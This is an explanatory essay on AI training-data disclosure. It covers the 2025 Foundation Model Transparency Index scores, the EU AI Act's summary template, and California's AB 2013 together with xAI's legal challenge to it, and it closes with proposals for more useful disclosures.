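A foundation model is a large model, such as GPT or Claude, that can serve as the basis for many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index, published in December 2025. A company earns a point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators on which it has published enough information. Of these indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Twenty are about training data.

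A developer can earn a point on one of the data indicators by disclosing its five largest sources of licensed data, and on another by disclosing the instructions it gave the people who wrote new data for it. The index measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company can also earn a point by disclosing that it trains on its users' chats.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports about themselves. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers then separately scored all 13 companies on 100 indicators. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to the record, which raised the average by nearly ten points. A score therefore partly reflects how much work a company was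 willing to do for the index.

Companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

### Scores on training data

Training data was one of the weakest areas, as in both earlier editions. The table converts the published percentages into points for two groups of indicators, data acquisition and data properties. The first covers where the data came from, and the second covers its size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can obtain or recreate it.

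| Company | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 |
| Google | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models' weights, but the only property of their training data they disclosed was its size.

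Wan and colleagues attribute the secrecy partly to copyright lawsuits and competition. But IBM faces the same pressures and still earned every point for disclosing what goes into its model, so they conclude that disclosure is largely a company's own choice. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know what a model was trained on before they build a product with it.

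IBM is an imperfect example for OpenAI or Anthropic, though. It reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, so a rival would gain little by copying it. IBM's case shows that a company can disclose its training data and stay in business, but not that a frontier company could do so with as little competitive risk.

IBM disclosed spending $4 million on processing data and $2 million each on searching for good training settings, the final pretraining run, and post-training. Data processing therefore cost twice as much as the final pretraining run. For the leading companies, outsiders have to guess at this ratio from suppliers' revenue and leaked budgets. Writer also disclosed its costs, about $7–8 million, but divided them into computing and research without giving a figure for data. Voluntary disclosures are hard to compare when companies choose their own categories.

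### Why the 2025 average is hard to compare with 2024

The 17-point fall exaggerates how much companies changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging old ones, and made several of them stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several of its model's abilities. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few changes made points easier to earn, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

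The set of companies scored also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Their average was 21.5. Without them, the overall 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall in the average score.

Some of the remaining decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, and Mistral lost 37, more than two thirds. Mistral's drop is harder to interpret because the company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies could use those reports to publish information for the first time, so a company that stops writing them can lose points without removing anything from its website. The share of contacted companies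 that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, which is probably clearer evidence of declining openness than the average score.

### The EU's training-data summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, for new models, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027, to comply. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. It should help copyright owners and others enforce their rights, while taking account of the need to protect trade secrets.

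In July 2025, the European Commission published a template that strikes this balance by requiring more detail about public sources than about private ones. A developer must name the large public datasets it used. For pages it crawled itself, it must name its crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer. For licensed material, a developer only has to say whether it has agreements with rights holders and what types of content they cover.

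The template also asks whether the developer used data from its customers and whether it trained on synthetic data. If the synthetic data came from a model on the market, the developer must name the model. A truthful summary from a Chinese company would therefore reveal whether it had distilled Claude or GPT, at least for models it offers in the EU. But a company that broke the terms of use by distilling a model would have a reason not to name it.

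Disclosure of corpus size is much vaguer. For text, a developer chooses one of three ranges: under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. Olmo 3's training mix of about six trillion tokens would fall into the same range as a corpus a thousandth of that size. Such an answer is of almost no use to researchers who want to estimate data's contribution to progress.

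The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can request documents, order a developer to correct a summary, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the developer has completed the summary properly, but does not check each work in the corpus for copyright infringement.

Wan and colleagues expected the EU rule to improve disclosure about training data in later editions of their index. They finished the 2025 edition before the Commission could fine anyone, so the scores can't show whether the rule works. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored 11.2 points higher than the others, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models. The training data summary required by the EU rule is compulsory whether or not a company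 signs the code.

### California's AB 2013

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, which the newsletter Popular AI (2026) lists in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Three concern the datasets' origin: their sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain material protected by copyright or other rights. Five concern their contents: the kinds of data, the number of data points, personal information, aggregate information about consumers, and synthetic data. The other four are the data's purpose, how and why the developer cleaned it, when the developer collected it, and when the developer first used it.

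AB 2013 covers generative AI systems, paid or free, that have been released or substantially updated since January 1, 2022 and that people in California can use. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, and it applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it. It exempts only certain systems for security, aircraft and national defence. Unlike some other AI laws, it has no exception for trade secrets.

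California's training data disclosure law doesn't set its own penalty. A state legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. The disclosure law also doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs, because its twelve topics are broad and developers can answer many of them with ranges or estimates.

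OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries around the time the law took effect, and xAI published one while suing to overturn it. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to the summary, collection began around 2018. xAI's summary lists similar sources.

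### Who can use OpenAI's summary

California says the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge their limitations. Four people with practical questions could test this on OpenAI's summary.

An illustrator might want to know whether OpenAI trained on her drawings. If they were on the public web, they might be in the corpus, but she could have guessed that without the disclosure. The date helps very little, since drawings she took down before 2018 may survive in web archives that OpenAI could have used later. In principle the EU template would help her more. If she posted her work on a large art-sharing site, that site's domain would probably be in the top 10%, though her own small website almost certainly wouldn't be. Even a listed domain would show only that OpenAI took material from the site, not whether that material included her drawings.

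A man who has discussed his health with ChatGPT can learn from OpenAI's summary that the company uses some information from users, but not whether that includes his own conversations. His account settings are more useful, because he can turn training off there. Someone who has never used ChatGPT but whose address appears on an old web page learns even less from the summary. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that it doesn't explicitly say whether OpenAI captured private information. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI don't say whether data deleted at a user's request is also removed from the training corpus.

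To check whether a model has seen the questions in a coding test, a researcher would need to search the corpus, or at least know when data collection for that model ended so that she could write or find newer questions. OpenAI's summary combines all its systems, so its start date of 2018 doesn't help her. The EU template includes the latest date of data collection for each model, which would let her compare the model's results on questions from before and after that date. She could do more with this date than with all of OpenAI's broad categories.

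The two summaries give a business customer, such as an insurer, little basis for choosing between OpenAI and xAI, because they list nearly the same kinds of sources. They don't show how much insurance material each model trained on or how much of the data the companies licensed. A large customer can ask about both while negotiating a contract, and has more power than the illustrator to get an answer.

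So each of them learns from the summary roughly what a well-informed person would already have assumed. The summary does have some value as an official statement, because if OpenAI had said that it used no customer data and a lawsuit later showed otherwise, the state would have evidence of deception. But a company can avoid this risk by making its statement broad enough to cover almost anything.

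### xAI's challenge

xAI thinks that even this much disclosure is unlawful. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint as saying that training datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public". In its request for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for xAI during the case, the company said that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

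The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court recognised in 1984 that trade secrets can count as such property. Julius Hattingh of the Institute for Law & AI explains the argument in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026). Information is a trade secret if a company has kept it from competitors and it has economic value because they don't know it. A detailed recipe easily meets this test, but a general description usually doesn't, because a competitor can't do much with it.

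xAI makes the takings claim in two forms. It first argues that California is in effect seizing the secret, as if it had built a road across the company's land. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won this argument about a trade secret. xAI also argues that the law damages its property so badly that it amounts to a taking. Courts decide such claims by weighing the economic harm, the public purpose of the rule, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information private.

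Hattingh thinks both claims are weak, because xAI could say that it filters its data without revealing how. He also notes that California already requires disclosures about products such as cleaning fluids and cookware, and that a company entering a new industry should expect new rules. The law's reach back to 2022 favours xAI, however. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, but a company can't undo the release of a model four years ago.

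Research on open corpora gives some support to xAI's broader worry, because it shows that a short disclosure can give away something valuable. The DCLM group improved its models just by changing the examples it used to train its quality filter, and a rival could learn from one sentence which examples worked best. But AB 2013 doesn't clearly require developers to disclose that detail, and xAI's published summary lists only broad groups of sources.

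Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court refused the injunction in early March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Describing a specific secret in court could reveal it, but courts can let a company file documents under seal, so this risk doesn't fully excuse the lack of detail.

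### The free-speech argument

xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds its Grok models. The outcome depends largely on which test the judges apply.

| Test | Who favours it | What California would have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | xAI | A compelling interest, and a rule closely fitted to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Judge Bernal, in his March ruling | A substantial interest that the rule directly serves |
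| Relaxed review | California and several outside groups | A factual disclosure that informs users without undue burden |

California says the summaries are commercial speech, like other factual information about a product, because they help consumers choose between models. The Knight Institute at Columbia University supports the relaxed test in a brief described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems, and that accurate information helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. xAI replies that the state is requiring it to speak because the state disagrees with its views, which would call for the strict test.

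The choice of test could also affect disclosure laws that don't concern training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Even the intermediate test would give companies more grounds to sue and delay new rules. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten these laws less, partly because both exempt trade secrets.

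The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because AB 2013 doesn't say how detailed a "high-level" summary must be. California can defend the law more easily by insisting that it requires very little, but the public then gets less from it. If the state later demanded lists of datasets or filtering rules, xAI's trade-secret argument would become much stronger.

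The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. It is deciding only whether to suspend AB 2013 for xAI while the case continues, so a ruling for California wouldn't end the dispute. The law remains in force in the meantime.

### Orr's criticism

Will Orr agrees that the first summaries are too vague, but doubts that longer lists would solve the problem. In October 2026 he argued that knowing what data a dataset contains doesn't explain why a company included that data or how anyone could contest the decision. Developers build datasets by trial and error but later describe the process as a neat series of steps, which hides the points where they could have chosen differently.

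Web crawling is one of his examples. Outsiders don't know how the leading companies' crawlers find new pages or which pages they fetch first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked English-language sites run by institutions. A list of domains would show the result but not the ranking rule that produced it. Similarly, nobody could have worked out C4's punctuation filter from a list of the websites that remained.

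Disclosure is more useful when it includes a company's reasons. Authors learned from the record of Bartz v. Anthropic why the company had avoided licences and why it valued books so highly, which they could not have learned from a list of titles.

But the same case shows that Orr underrates lists. Owners could claim their payments only because there was a list of works to check. A novelist who wants compensation needs to know that her book is in the corpus much more than why it is there. Orr's argument applies better to people who want to change how a company chooses its data, such as speakers of a language whose text the company's filters mostly discard.

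If developers already turn messy decisions into neat accounts, a law that requires explanations may simply produce more of those accounts. Records made when the decisions were taken would be harder to tidy up. A developer could show which filters it tested, how each affected its scores, and which groups of pages the chosen filter removed. Ai2 did something close to this when it explained how it had handled duplicates for Olmo 3.

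In 2026 California lawmakers again considered AB 412, a bill that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the information the bill would require "often does not exist". Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or draws a picture, and no register covers every work, so a developer can't reliably find the owners of billions of web pages.

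That objection is a good one against a list of owners but weaker against a list of sources, because a crawler has to know the address of every page it fetches. An illustrator can search LAION's public image links for her own website without LAION having to work out who owns each picture. A developer could publish a similar index and let owners find their own work.

### What a more useful disclosure would contain

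The most useful change would be for companies to describe each model separately. Researchers and customers can't learn about the model they are using from a summary that covers every system a company has released since 2022. The table lists five other items companies could disclose, who each would help, and what each would give away.

| Item | Who could use it | What it would reveal to rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
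| The date on which collection for the model ended | Researchers, business customers | Almost nothing |
| Measured overlap with the tests the developer reports | Researchers, anyone comparing scores | Very little |
| Tokens from each type of source, including customers' chats, licensed text and synthetic data | People worried about privacy, business customers, forecasters | The general strategy |
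| A searchable list of crawled domains or addresses | Illustrators, writers, website owners | Which sites the company found worth crawling |
| The filters tested, the results, and the reasons for the final choice | Researchers, groups whose text the filters remove | A recipe they could copy |

Developers could disclose the first two items with so little effort that it's hard to see a good reason for withholding them. Leading companies already tell users roughly when a model's knowledge ends. Measuring overlap takes some computing, but string searches are routine. An overlap figure isn't a trade secret, though developers may dislike publishing one that makes their scores look less impressive.

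Token counts would show whether a company relies mainly on the public web or on data that nobody else has, which is the central factual question in the debate over closed data. But they would also show competitors where to invest. Ranges narrower than the EU's would preserve much of the benefit. For example, a developer could report each type of source to the nearest 10% of the corpus, which would distinguish a model trained largely on synthetic text from one trained mostly on web pages.

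Publishing a list of web addresses creates more legal risk than competitive harm, since rivals can crawl the public web themselves. Developers will probably resist publishing one for as long as US courts disagree about fair use. A law could make them less resistant by protecting companies that publish the list from the largest damages, although copyright owners would have reason to oppose such a law.

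The full record of filtering decisions is what companies have the best case for keeping private. Hattingh accepts that disclosure to a regulator could satisfy some of the public's interest in these details. The European Commission can already request documents that a developer hasn't published, but AB 2013 gives California no similar power. A regulator could check the public summary against the confidential record and report whether the summary was accurate, without publishing the record itself.
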